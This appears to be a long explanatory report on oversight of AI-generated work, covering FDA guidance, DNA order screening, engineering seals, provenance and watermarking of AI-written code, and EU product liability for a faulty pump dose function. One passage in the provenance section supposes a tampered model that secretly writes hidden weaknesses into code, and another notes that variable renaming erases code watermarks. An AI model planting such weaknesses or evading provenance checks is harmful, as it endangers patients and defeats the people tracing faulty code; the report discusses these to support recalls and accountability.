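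*AI Meets IPF*, an article from the company, presents the 30 months from the project's start to its first human trial as a possible benchmark for the industry. AI may well have shortened that stage, but each phase 3 patient still has to take the drug for a year.

### When AI supplies the evidence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that companies use to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but it expressly excludes drug discovery. A company can therefore use any model to find a molecule without having to show that the model is reliable, because the trials will test the molecule itself.

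The FDA recommends seven steps for AI within its scope. The company defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's exact role and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how bad the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples.

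| Use of AI | Reliance on the model | Consequence of a wrong decision | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |
| It checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, and staff also measure a sample from every batch | Low | High | Medium |

The FDA stresses that this risk is not "intrinsic to the model". Its approach would also suit the pump manufacturer's coding agent and resembles that of ISO 26262, which rates a tool partly by how well other checks would catch its errors.

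The guidance isn't binding and was still a draft in 2026, according to Drug Discovery News. But it draws on some experience, since the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency also released ten joint principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs.

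Leaving discovery out means the FDA doesn't have to decide which drugs count as AI-designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to approval of the drugs with that label. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus discovered the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that people disagree about whether that makes it AI-designed. If AI-designed drugs had their own approval process, someone would have to settle that question. Under the current rules, Takeda had to run the same kind of trials whatever the answer. Chovatiya's *Q&A* (2026) describes its two phase 3 trials, which had 693 and 1,108 patients and compared the drug with both a placebo and an existing treatment.

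Trials of this size can still miss rare dangers. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

### DNA

An AI system can propose a DNA sequence, but the sequence is only text until somebody makes the molecule. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check what they are making and for whom.

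The company's software compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a trained employee reviews the order, because the match may be one of the many harmless genes that dangerous organisms share with their relatives. The company also checks the customer's identity, institution and reason for ordering. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that the company would refuse to sell to a stranger. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

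Drug trials measure what a molecule does to people. Testing a suspicious DNA sequence that way would be unsafe, so screening relies mainly on resemblance to known dangers. Research has found that AI-redesigned sequences can be harder for this kind of screening to detect, and developers have updated their screening software in response. Checking the customer also helps, because a false identity or an implausible purpose is suspicious whatever the sequence looks like.

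Much of the screening of DNA orders began voluntarily. In 2009, companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. In 2024, the White House's science office published a framework under which researchers with federal funding should buy only from suppliers that screen. Whether the framework applied therefore depended on the customer's funding, although the screening itself assessed the order and the customer. A supplier that sold only to privately funded laboratories had no duty under the framework.

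In May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department regulate the suppliers directly. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would similarly make suppliers in the EU check both orders and customers. The European Parliament and the national governments have to agree on the text before it can become law.

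Direct regulation seems better than a condition on research funding. Under a voluntary scheme, a supplier that runs the checks pays for them and loses the orders it refuses, while a competitor that skips them has lower costs and may win those orders. A duty on every supplier removes that advantage, at least within the country that imposes it.

### Buildings

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer normally has to sign and seal the structural drawings for a large building. Engineers qualify for the licence through education, several years of experience and exams. The seal means the engineer prepared the work or had "responsible charge" of it, which requires control over the design rather than a glance at the finished drawings. The local building department can refuse a permit, and its inspectors can stop construction. If the design is negligent, the state licensing board can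 revoke the engineer's licence.

This arrangement already covers work by junior staff and calculations by ordinary software, so it extends naturally to AI. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer used AI to draft a report and to help with design documents. The board accepted the report because the engineer had checked it thoroughly. It found the work on the design documents unethical because the engineer had reviewed them only briefly, and they contained wrong dimensions and lacked required safety features. The American Society of Civil Engineers also maintains that AI cannot be held accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

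In September 2025 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose members inspect and value buildings, published a more detailed standard on AI, which became binding on members in March 2026. Surveyors must tell clients in writing when they intend to use AI for important parts of the work, and record whether they judge its output reliable.

An engineer's seal on a design gives little assurance if the engineer hasn't checked the design. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so the upper walkway's connections carried only that walkway's weight. The steel fabricator proposed two shorter sets of rods instead, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one, which roughly doubled the load on the upper connections. The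 engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings, but nobody there calculated the new load. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the firm's engineers.

The mistake resembles the pounds error because each walkway looked reasonable on its own, but the connection between them was dangerous. AI could make such mistakes harder to catch just by producing more to check. An engineer who works 40 hours a week can spend an hour on each of 40 drawings. If an AI system helps the firm produce 400, the engineer has six minutes for each, and no one can tell from the seal that the review was shorter.

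### What makes a gate work

These gates work best when three conditions hold. The design has to pass through a physical bottleneck, such as a factory or a building site, before it can hurt anyone. Somebody has to test it in a way that measures the danger. And somebody must be able to refuse it, preferably without losing money. The table adds two kinds of software for comparison.

| Artifact | Bottleneck | What the test measures | Who can refuse |
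|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Human trials, then legal sale | Effects on patients | The FDA |
| Synthetic DNA | The company that makes it | Resemblance to known dangers, and the customer's legitimacy | That company |
| Building | Construction | Calculated strength and compliance with the building code | The engineer and the building department |
| Dose function in a pump | Sale of the pump | How the pump behaves against its requirements | The manufacturer, and the FDA or a notified body |
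| Program that anyone can download | Usually none | Whatever its author decided to test | Usually only the person installing it |

The dose function compares well here because it can't deliver a drug without a pump. A manufacturer has to build that pump and, in the United States, normally needs FDA clearance to sell it. Cars and aircraft provide a similar bottleneck for the code inside them. The pump's manufacturer can add further control by designing it to run only software that carries the company's digital signature. Engineers can still copy the function freely, but the pump won't run any version that an authorized person hasn't approved and signed.

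A digital signature makes changes easier to detect than an engineer's seal does. If anyone changes a single character of the signed software, the signature no longer matches, whereas a builder may not notice that a sealed drawing is out of date. This is useful because software changes much more often than a drug or a building, and approving one version gives little assurance about the next. But a signature identifies who approved the code without showing how carefully they checked it.

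Software can also be tested fairly well. A manufacturer can run a dose function on millions of invented prescriptions in an afternoon, without risk to a patient, and can sometimes prove that the formula is right. But these tests cover only the conditions the tester thought of, whereas a drug trial uses real patients. The closest equivalent of a clinical trial would be nurses using the complete pump under realistic conditions.

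Ordinary software is weakest in giving engineers the power to refuse. Most programmers have no licence to lose, and an employer can usually release their code over their objections. American licensing boards tried to bring software engineers into the system with a professional exam that started in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the boards' national council dropped it in 2019. A similar licence for everyone who writes code would be excessive, since most programs can't injure anybody, but a named engineer with the authority to block a release would make sense for a pump's software.

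None of this helps when the code never enters a regulated product. A hospital pharmacist could ask a coding agent to put the same dose formula in a spreadsheet, then email it to 20 colleagues who start using it that afternoon. The formula could injure a patient as easily as the one in the pump, but no factory has to make the spreadsheet, and no outside body would normally see it before it is used. The hospital could require a second pharmacist to test such tools before anyone uses them, but this would depend on staff reporting them.

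## Tracing code back to the model that wrote it

Suppose the developer of the model behind the pump engineer's coding agent discovers that one version often lets large multiplications overflow when it writes code for small processors. As a result, a dose function works at a dose of 5 and fails at 8. The developer can retrain the model, but the functions it has already written stay in their products until somebody finds them. A record of which model wrote each function would make them much easier to find. That record is part of a function's provenance, which covers where the function came from, who or what made it and how it has changed since.

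Carmakers handle recalls this way. When they learn of a bad batch of brake hoses, they look up which cars received them. Similar records for code could save a lot of review time. If the pump's software has 20,000 functions and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, checking them all takes 5,000 hours. If records show that the faulty version wrote only 600 of them, checking those takes 150 hours.

Some recalls need no provenance at all. If a flaw has a recognisable form, a company can search its code for that form, and the search will also find the same mistake in code that people wrote. Provenance helps most when nobody can say what the flaw looks like. If an insider had tampered with a model so that it occasionally wrote a hidden weakness, the only sensible starting point would be everything the model had written. (It would do nothing for the pounds error, where the function itself is correct.)

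### Where the record gets lost

When the agent writes the dose function, the record is nearly complete, because the session log normally contains the request, the code and some indication of the model. The engineer then renames two variables and commits the function (saves it to the project's version history) under the engineer's own name. After that, the link to the model weakens at almost every step.

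| Stage | What could link the function to the model | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent's session log | Somebody deletes the log |
| Edit | A comparison of the code with the log | The engineer renames or rewrites parts of it |
| Commit | A label in the version history | The engineer leaves the label out, or a colleague removes it |
| Build | A signed record of the source code used | The source code doesn't name the model |
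| Product | A list of software components | The list names whole packages, not single functions |
| Second pump | The first pump's version history | An engineer pastes the function into a new project |

Even a digital signature can stop matching the code it was made for. Blake (2026) withdrew a proposal for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, after other developers pointed out that its signatures covered the whole source tree. Kernel developers send changes by email, and maintainers apply them to a version that has since moved on, so most of the signatures would no longer have matched.

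### The accountability horizon

Even if every company kept good records, nobody would have a complete record. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can see the "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, but it may know little about anyone beyond them.

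The pump manufacturer has a contract with the agent's maker, which may switch between several models without telling customers which one it used. The model's developer knows that the agent's maker sends it requests, but not that one of the resulting functions went into a pump. Outsiders can't easily trace the connection either. Cen and colleagues needed more than 13,000 public documents to make even an incomplete map of the AI supply chain.

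A recall can work without a complete record of where a product went if each company can contact the businesses it supplied. EU food law already requires food businesses to be able to identify who supplied their ingredients and which businesses they sold to, so a warning about contaminated flour can pass from the mill to the bakery to the shop. For code, the model's developer would warn the makers of coding agents, they would warn the customers whose sessions used the faulty version, and those customers would check their products.

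A company can't relay a warning to its customers if it has no list of them. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't know who downloaded them, and an open-source project can't know who copied its code. In those cases, the only option would be a public warning, which would help only companies that had recorded which model wrote their code.

### Labels on commits

The simplest record of an AI system's help is a line in the commit message. The Linux kernel project tried this in 2026, and that trial is the best evidence so far of how such a rule works among thousands of contributors.

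In a 2025 discussion of a disclosure tag, a developer asked what automation or tracking would ever use it. Kernel maintainers still agreed at their summit late that year that contributors should disclose their tools and that a human must answer for every change. The resulting policy shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). It called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model version, which a recall would need.

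In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a change by Christian Brauner that replaced the model name and version in the tag with "LLM", for large language model. Brauner argued that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, whom Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes, gave another reason: some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. The shorter tag then appeared in the Linux kernel documentation. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags altogether.

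Compliance was poor. In an early test version of Linux 7.2, 706 commits carried the tag, about 5% of the total, according to a message on the kernel mailing list. The share for Linux 7.3 was about 10% of 18,533 commits, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors didn't know the rule and others deliberately ignored it. Maintainers couldn't do much about this because people can deny using AI and "there is no definite proof", as another participant in the debate put it.

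A reviewer could infer very little from a missing label. If half of all commits had AI help but only 10% of all commits were labelled, then 40 of every 90 unlabelled commits, or 44%, had AI help.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag in a thread on abolishing it, saying it was already useful for many changes in his areas. Linuxiac reports that by October he supported removing it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers must understand their code whatever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested that the project forbid compilers too.

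The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer asks for the tag, which permanently recorded who wrote the code. The person who submits AI-generated code must still review all of it and take full responsibility. The document also still requires information about how well the code was checked, since an agent that fixes a bug must state whether it failed to build or test the fix.

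Information about AI use may survive outside the commit. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, but in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. That helps the reviewer when the change is submitted, but is much less useful in a recall five years later, because the cover letter isn't part of the commit and somebody would have to search old emails and match them to the code.

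Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, makes a similar distinction. Its contributors must disclose AI help but may not credit an AI tool in the commit itself, according to the policy quoted in a message in the kernel debate.

Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught his agent to list what it had done, such as design, code or tests. This suggestion from the July discussion deserved more attention, because a reviewer can use such a list to see whether one model wrote both the code and its tests, which is more useful than knowing only that AI was involved.

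### Signed build records and component lists

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of rules for recording how source code becomes a finished program. The build service calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. It issues a record linking that fingerprint to the version of the source code and the build process. SLSA's first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires the build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to have strong protections against tampering, including by the people whose code it is building.

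Such a record can show that somebody swapped the pump's software after the build, or built it from the wrong source. It doesn't establish who wrote the source. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) describes SLSA as a framework that requires proof of authorship, but SLSA's build levels don't require it. If the engineer commits the agent's function under their own name, the build record will be accurate and will lead back to the engineer.

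Build records are still valuable in a recall. Once the manufacturer knows the dose function is faulty, it can use them to find every version of the pump's software built from source containing that function. Even without a label, the version history narrows the search because it dates each commit, and a function that predates the faulty model's release can't have come from that model.

Component lists are less helpful for tracing code than they sound. The law already makes many manufacturers keep a software bill of materials, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI. In *AIGen*, a paper about a tool that fills in such lists automatically, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) say an AI bill of materials covers the model's architecture and version, its datasets, the training setup and the software it runs on. All of this describes AI inside a product. The pump contains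 an ordinary formula, so its manufacturer would have no AI to list.

A manufacturer could add the coding agent to the list as a tool used to make the pump's software, but that entry wouldn't show which of the 20,000 functions the agent wrote. Automatically generated lists also contain mistakes. In a test on eight projects, Pepe and colleagues rated 91% of the 124 fields their tool produced as perfect or good. Information copied directly from other software was reliable, but a language model's summaries of code and documents sometimes included invented details.

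### A watermark test, step by step

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the code, so it can remain even when a label is missing. Many methods create the pattern by nudging the model's choice of tokens, which requires access to the model. PromptMark (Fahad et al.) only adds instructions to the prompt, so the maker of a coding agent could use it with someone else's model.

The method uses a secret key to select a set of "green" letters. The prompt asks the model to begin variable names and comments with those letters wherever it can. People also use green letters. In the two collections of Python code that Fahad and colleagues studied, the natural rate was roughly 52% to 62%, depending on the settings. The detector therefore looks for more green letters than chance would explain.

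Let *n* be the number of names, *g* the number that start with a green letter and *r* the natural rate. A standard statistic for this kind of test is:

z = (g − rn) ÷ √(rn(1 − r))

Suppose a module has 40 names, 36 of them green, and the natural rate is 60%. Unmarked code would have 24 green names on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so z = 12 ÷ 3.1, or about 3.9. It would have 36 or more about three times in 100,000. The table gives exact probabilities for this module and for a five-name version of the dose function, with the alarm set at 1%.

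| Code | Green names | Probability by chance | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module, as the agent wrote it | 36 of 40 | 0.003% | Yes |
| Module, after someone renames 20 green names | About 28 of 40 | 13% | No |
| Dose function, as the agent wrote it | 5 of 5 | 8% | No |
| Dose function, after the engineer renames two variables | 3 of 5 | 68% | No |

The dose function is too short to test, because detection requires at least ten names even when all of them are green. Compiling the program also discards comments and usually most names, so an investigator who had only the pump's installed software would find no trace of this watermark.

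A wrong estimate of the natural rate can also mislead investigators. Code for pumps often uses words such as "dose", "drug" and "delivery". If D is a green letter and the true natural rate in pump software is 80%, people would produce at least 36 green names out of 40 about 8% of the time. Fahad and colleagues recommend estimating the rate from the developer's own code, which a manufacturer could do but an outside investigator might not be able to.

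PromptMark was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on short Python problems. In most settings, it detected more than 90% of watermarked programs and wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of the others. About 90% of the watermarked programs worked correctly. These are good results for a method that needs no access to the model, but most production code is longer, has several authors and has been edited.

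Editing is the main weakness of code watermarks. Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) found in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* that simple changes, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs, could erase them without affecting what the program does. Programmers rename variables all the time, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

Whether the error rates are acceptable depends on the purpose. Suppose a company scans 100,000 functions, of which the faulty model wrote 2,000. With 90% detection and 1% false alarms, the scan correctly flags 1,800, wrongly flags 980 and misses 200. In a recall, a false alarm takes a reviewer 15 minutes to check, while a miss may leave a dangerous function in a pump, so the company should accept more false alarms to reduce the misses. A project that wanted to ban contributors for hiding their use of AI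 would need to accept more misses to reduce the false alarms.

### Guessing the author from style

Classifiers don't need cooperation from the model's developer or the agent's maker. They use examples to learn stylistic habits, such as how an author names variables, writes comments or nests loops, and then estimate who wrote a new piece of code.

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues trained a classifier on C programs from known models. On clean test sets, it identified which of five models had written a program 95.4% of the time and distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

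Identifying which model wrote a piece of code would be harder in a recall than in that experiment. The classifier chose among models it had already seen, so it would have to be retrained for each new release, and it could attribute a function from an unknown model to the wrong one. Agents also adapt to the code around them, and companies use formatting tools that remove much of what is distinctive. A five-line formula leaves little room for style. A classifier can suggest where to look first, but its guess is too weak to settle who wrote a particular function, which may later matter in court.

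### The EU's marking duty leaves out code

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Source code might count as text because it consists of characters.

The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July exempt code from the duty to mark AI-generated content. The exemption covers anything written in a programming language for a computer to interpret, compile or execute, along with configuration files and software libraries. Comments that form an integral part of the code may also be exempt. Code is exempt because the duty is meant to protect people from deception, and few people could be deceived about the world by a function that calculates a dose. Reed Smith notes that the final version expanded the list of exempt content and explicitly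 excludes source code.

The accompanying code of practice doesn't fill the gap because it covers the same four kinds of content, as Tech Policy Press explains. Signing it is also voluntary, according to PPC Land. Even for content that must be marked, the European Commission doesn't require providers to keep a full history of its origin and changes. A mark could therefore show that AI made something without showing which model made it or when.

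The rules for designs are slightly different. An AI-generated engineering design needs no mark if it is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it, and nobody intends to share it outside the company. A drawing sent to an outside contractor would fail the last condition. Article 50 also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but the guidelines treat that fact as obvious for coding assistants available only to professional developers.

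These exclusions make sense for a rule about deception, but they produce an odd result for the pump. If the manufacturer has an AI system write both the instruction manual for nurses and the function that calculates the dose, the manual's text will normally need a mark but the function will not.

### Should the law require labels?

Supporters of labels argue that people can't learn from failures they can't trace. LPAR says that if terrible defects appear in the kernel, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. Researchers have the same problem when comparing defects across models, and a developer that never hears about its model's mistakes is less likely to correct them.

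The main objection is that AI will soon help write nearly all code. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* suggests that parts of the Linux kernel are already close to that point. If 95% of a company's functions carry an AI label, searching only the labelled ones reduces the work by just 5%. Reviewers might also check unlabelled code less carefully, although it may be just as risky.

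Critics would rather spend the effort on verifying the code. In their study of security data, Nong and colleagues distinguish between merely labelling code as flawed and demonstrating the flaw with a working attack. Similarly, labelling the dose function as AI-written gives a reviewer a reason to suspect it, but testing it at a dose of 8 reveals the overflow.

The objection is convincing against a label that reads only "AI", but much weaker against a record of the model's version. If 20 versions had each written an equal share of the pump's 20,000 functions, knowing the version would cut the search to 1,000 functions, even if people had written none of the code. Verification can't entirely replace that record, because a recall is needed when earlier tests missed something.

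The kernel's experience also applies less to manufacturers, because kernel maintainers accept code from thousands of people whose computers they can't inspect. A pump manufacturer employs its engineers, chooses their coding agents and can have the software record the model's version with every commit. IEC 62304 already requires it to track its development tools. The record can stay private, so the complaint about free advertising doesn't apply, and an auditor can compare it with the agent's usage logs.

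A law that required labels on all code would therefore be hard to enforce and would mostly produce useless labels. A narrower duty seems worthwhile for safety-critical products. The manufacturer would record the model's name and version, the date and the lines it wrote, and keep that record for as long as the product is in use. The agent's maker would have to pass on warnings from the model's developer and supply the version, which the manufacturer often can't see. A manufacturer that had lost the record would have to check all 20,000 functions.

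## Who pays when generated code causes harm

The duties described so far are meant to prevent injuries, while product liability law determines who pays when someone is injured anyway. An injured person can bring a claim without waiting for a regulator and, in the EU, doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The manufacturer pays if a defect in its product caused the harm, even if it tested the product thoroughly.

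The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December.) A pump sold before the cutoff normally stays under the older rules, even if it injures somebody in 2030.

### Software and source code

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software sold without a device was a product. The European Union's adopted directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product whether it runs inside a pump, on a phone or as an online service. This includes AI systems, whose providers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into its pump, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects, but the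 volunteers who wrote it are not.

Under the directive, information is not a product, and recital 13 gives e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. The German medical-device association BVMed (2026) also lists pure source code among the exclusions from the new rules. The recital gives as a reason for covering software that it can cause damage when a computer executes it, and source code by itself does not cause damage in that way.

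The boundary is clear for the dose function once the manufacturer has compiled it and installed it in a pump, because it is then part of the pump's software. The boundary is less clear for a language such as Python, where the computer runs the same file that the programmer edits. A sensible test would be whether the supplier delivered the code to be run or to be read, but the directive doesn't define "mere", and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

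Under a separate rule for designs, a "digital manufacturing file" is a product if it contains the information needed to make an object by controlling a machine automatically, as a 3D printer file does. The explanatory memorandum to Germany's bill, published by the Bundestag, contrasts this with an ordinary plan for a physical product, where the manufacturer is the company that commissioned the plan, not someone who only drew it.

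| Artifact | Is it a product? |
|---|---|
| Dose function compiled into the pump's software | Yes, as part of the software |
| The same function as text in a chat window | Probably not |
| File that makes a 3D printer produce the pump's mounting bracket | Yes, if a business developed or supplied it |
| Drawing of the bracket for a machinist to read | No |
| Table of recommended doses in an e-book | No |

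If an AI company sold the pump manufacturer both a printing file for a bracket and source code, only the printing file would clearly be a product. That difference is hard to justify, because a printer turns the file into a bracket without a person's help, much as a compiler turns source code into a working program.

Information can still create liability under other laws. In 2026, for example, a German court held Google liable for its AI-generated summaries. That ruling couldn't have been based on the new directive, which didn't yet apply.

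### Defects and updates

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, and expectations are particularly high for life-sustaining medical devices. Courts must consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable use, its interaction with other products and the relevant safety rules. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule suits software well, since every pump with the same version contains the same function.

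Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control. This includes defects caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety. A product stays under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a pump was safe when sold in 2027, but an update in 2029 contains a faulty dose function written by an AI agent. The manufacturer is liable as if the function had been there from the start.

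Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. It wouldn't help the pump manufacturer with a simple mistake in arithmetic or units. An AI company might try it for an obscure flaw in a model, although published studies of models' coding errors would weaken its argument. Member states can exclude the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft excludes it, while most of the other published drafts keep it.

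An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the particular product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An ordinary update doesn't restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does.

### Evidence and compensation

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The manufacturer has most of the evidence, so once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order it to disclose what is relevant. According to Freshfields, this could include source code, algorithms and training data, though courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

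A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the court accepts that the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, it presumes that the defect caused the harm. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as possible sources of such difficulty. The defendant can challenge all of these presumptions.

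Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used even partly for work. National law decides whether compensation extends to pain and suffering. The old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), and member states can't cap total compensation.

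Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover the income it lost while its pumps were out of service. If a faulty veterinary pump killed an animal, a pet's owner could probably claim, since a pet would normally count as private property, but a racing stable that lost a horse probably could not.

### Is the pump manufacturer liable?

Two versions of the overdose lead to different answers about who is liable. In the first, the agent's function divides by the concentration times 100 instead of times 1,000, so for the usual prescription the pump delivers about 131 millilitres per hour instead of 13.1. In the second, the function is correct but the touchscreen supplies the patient's weight in pounds, so the pump delivers 28.9 millilitres per hour.

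The pump manufacturer is liable in both cases, because the pump didn't provide the safety that a patient is entitled to expect. It doesn't matter who wrote the function, and the patient doesn't need to know about the agent. If the pump's log shows a rate ten times the prescribed one, a court could well treat that as an obvious malfunction.

The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming somebody else. If a nurse could have noticed the rate but didn't, the manufacturer still owes full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of that from the hospital. A term in the purchase contract can't limit the patient's claim either.

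### Is the software supplier liable?

If the manufacturer had bought the finished dose software from a contractor whose engineer used the agent, the software would be a component of the pump. The contractor would be liable together with the manufacturer if the software was defective and made the pump defective. The patient could claim the full amount from either company, which matters if one is bankrupt.

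Under a special defence, a component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect is due to the finished product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions. The contractor couldn't use this defence for the wrong divisor unless the manufacturer had specified the wrong formula. It probably could use it for the pounds error if its documentation stated that the weight must be in kilograms. If the documentation didn't mention a unit, the patient could argue that the component was defective because its instructions were incomplete.

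If the pump manufacturer compensates the patient, it can try to recover the money from the contractor. The directive lets a manufacturer waive this right by contract if the software firm is small or very small. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left that rule out, and that Germany considered its existing contract law sufficient.

The exclusion of source code matters if the contractor delivered only source code and the manufacturer compiled it, because the contractor could then argue that it had supplied information rather than a product. But the directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product, a broader definition than the one it gives for a product. In the reasons for its bill, the German government accepts that the maker of a component can be liable even if the component is not itself a product,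 though its main example is an online service.

The better view is that the contractor is liable. It sold the code to a pump manufacturer to run in a pump, and compiling the code is a routine step that doesn't correct a wrong divisor. A contractor shouldn't escape liability by leaving that step to its customer. The counterargument is that recital 13 excludes source code without an exception for components, and that the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a *product*.

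### Is the tool that wrote a component a component?

A component has to be integrated into the product or connected with it. The coding agent and the model behind it aren't components, just as they aren't under the Cyber Resilience Act, because neither was ever part of the pump.

By contrast, an online AI service that sets the pump's rate is a "related service" under the directive, meaning a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. If the manufacturer agreed to the connection, the service is a component and its provider can be liable alongside the manufacturer. Similarly, MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* explains that a company whose commercial model is part of a car's driving system could be liable together with the carmaker.

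The maker of the coding agent might still be liable for the function in two other ways. One would be to treat the agent's maker as the function's manufacturer, but this argument is weak because the pump manufacturer decided what the function should do, edited it and put it on the market. The agent's maker could also reply that it supplied only source code, though that reply would face the same objection as the contractor's.

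A stronger claim would treat the agent itself as the defective product. The agent is software, the company sells it, and the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, including people who have never used it. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the tools behind an online service. If a defective tool causes harm, its developer can be liable even when the service itself is not a product.

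The patient would face two difficulties with this claim. The first is showing that the agent was defective. The public may not be entitled to expect a general coding tool to get every function right, particularly if its maker tells customers to test the output. The patient could answer that warnings don't cure a defect, and that one wrong dose function in 100 is too many for a tool sold to medical-device companies. The maker's advertising would matter, because the test for a defect takes into account how the product was presented.

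The second difficulty is causation, which the European Law Institute warns may be hard to prove when software's output only prompted a person to make the decision that led to harm. Here an engineer accepted the function, and the manufacturer tested and sold the pump. National law decides whether those decisions break the causal link. They probably shouldn't break it automatically, since the agent's maker expects people to use the code, but a court may well see the manufacturer's inadequate testing as the main cause.

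If the agent is defective because of its model, the model counts as a defective component and the model's provider can be liable too. A free and open-source model is exempt if it is supplied outside any business activity. The directive also covers products that a business gives away, so a model isn't exempt just because it is free of charge.

| Party | Function has the wrong divisor | Touchscreen supplies pounds |
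|---|---|---|
| Pump manufacturer | Liable | Liable |
| Contractor that supplied the dose software | Liable | Probably not, if it specified kilograms |
| Maker of the coding agent | Possibly, but hard to prove | Very unlikely |
| Provider of the model | Only if the model made the agent defective | Very unlikely |

Missing records make the last two claims even harder. A court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence that the defendant has, and the directive doesn't cover disclosure by companies the patient hasn't sued. If the pump manufacturer deleted the session log, the patient may never learn which agent wrote the function. The manufacturer would have the same problem if it tried to recover its costs from the agent's maker, and the agent's standard terms might rule out that claim anyway. The manufacturer or its insurer would probably pay the whole amount.

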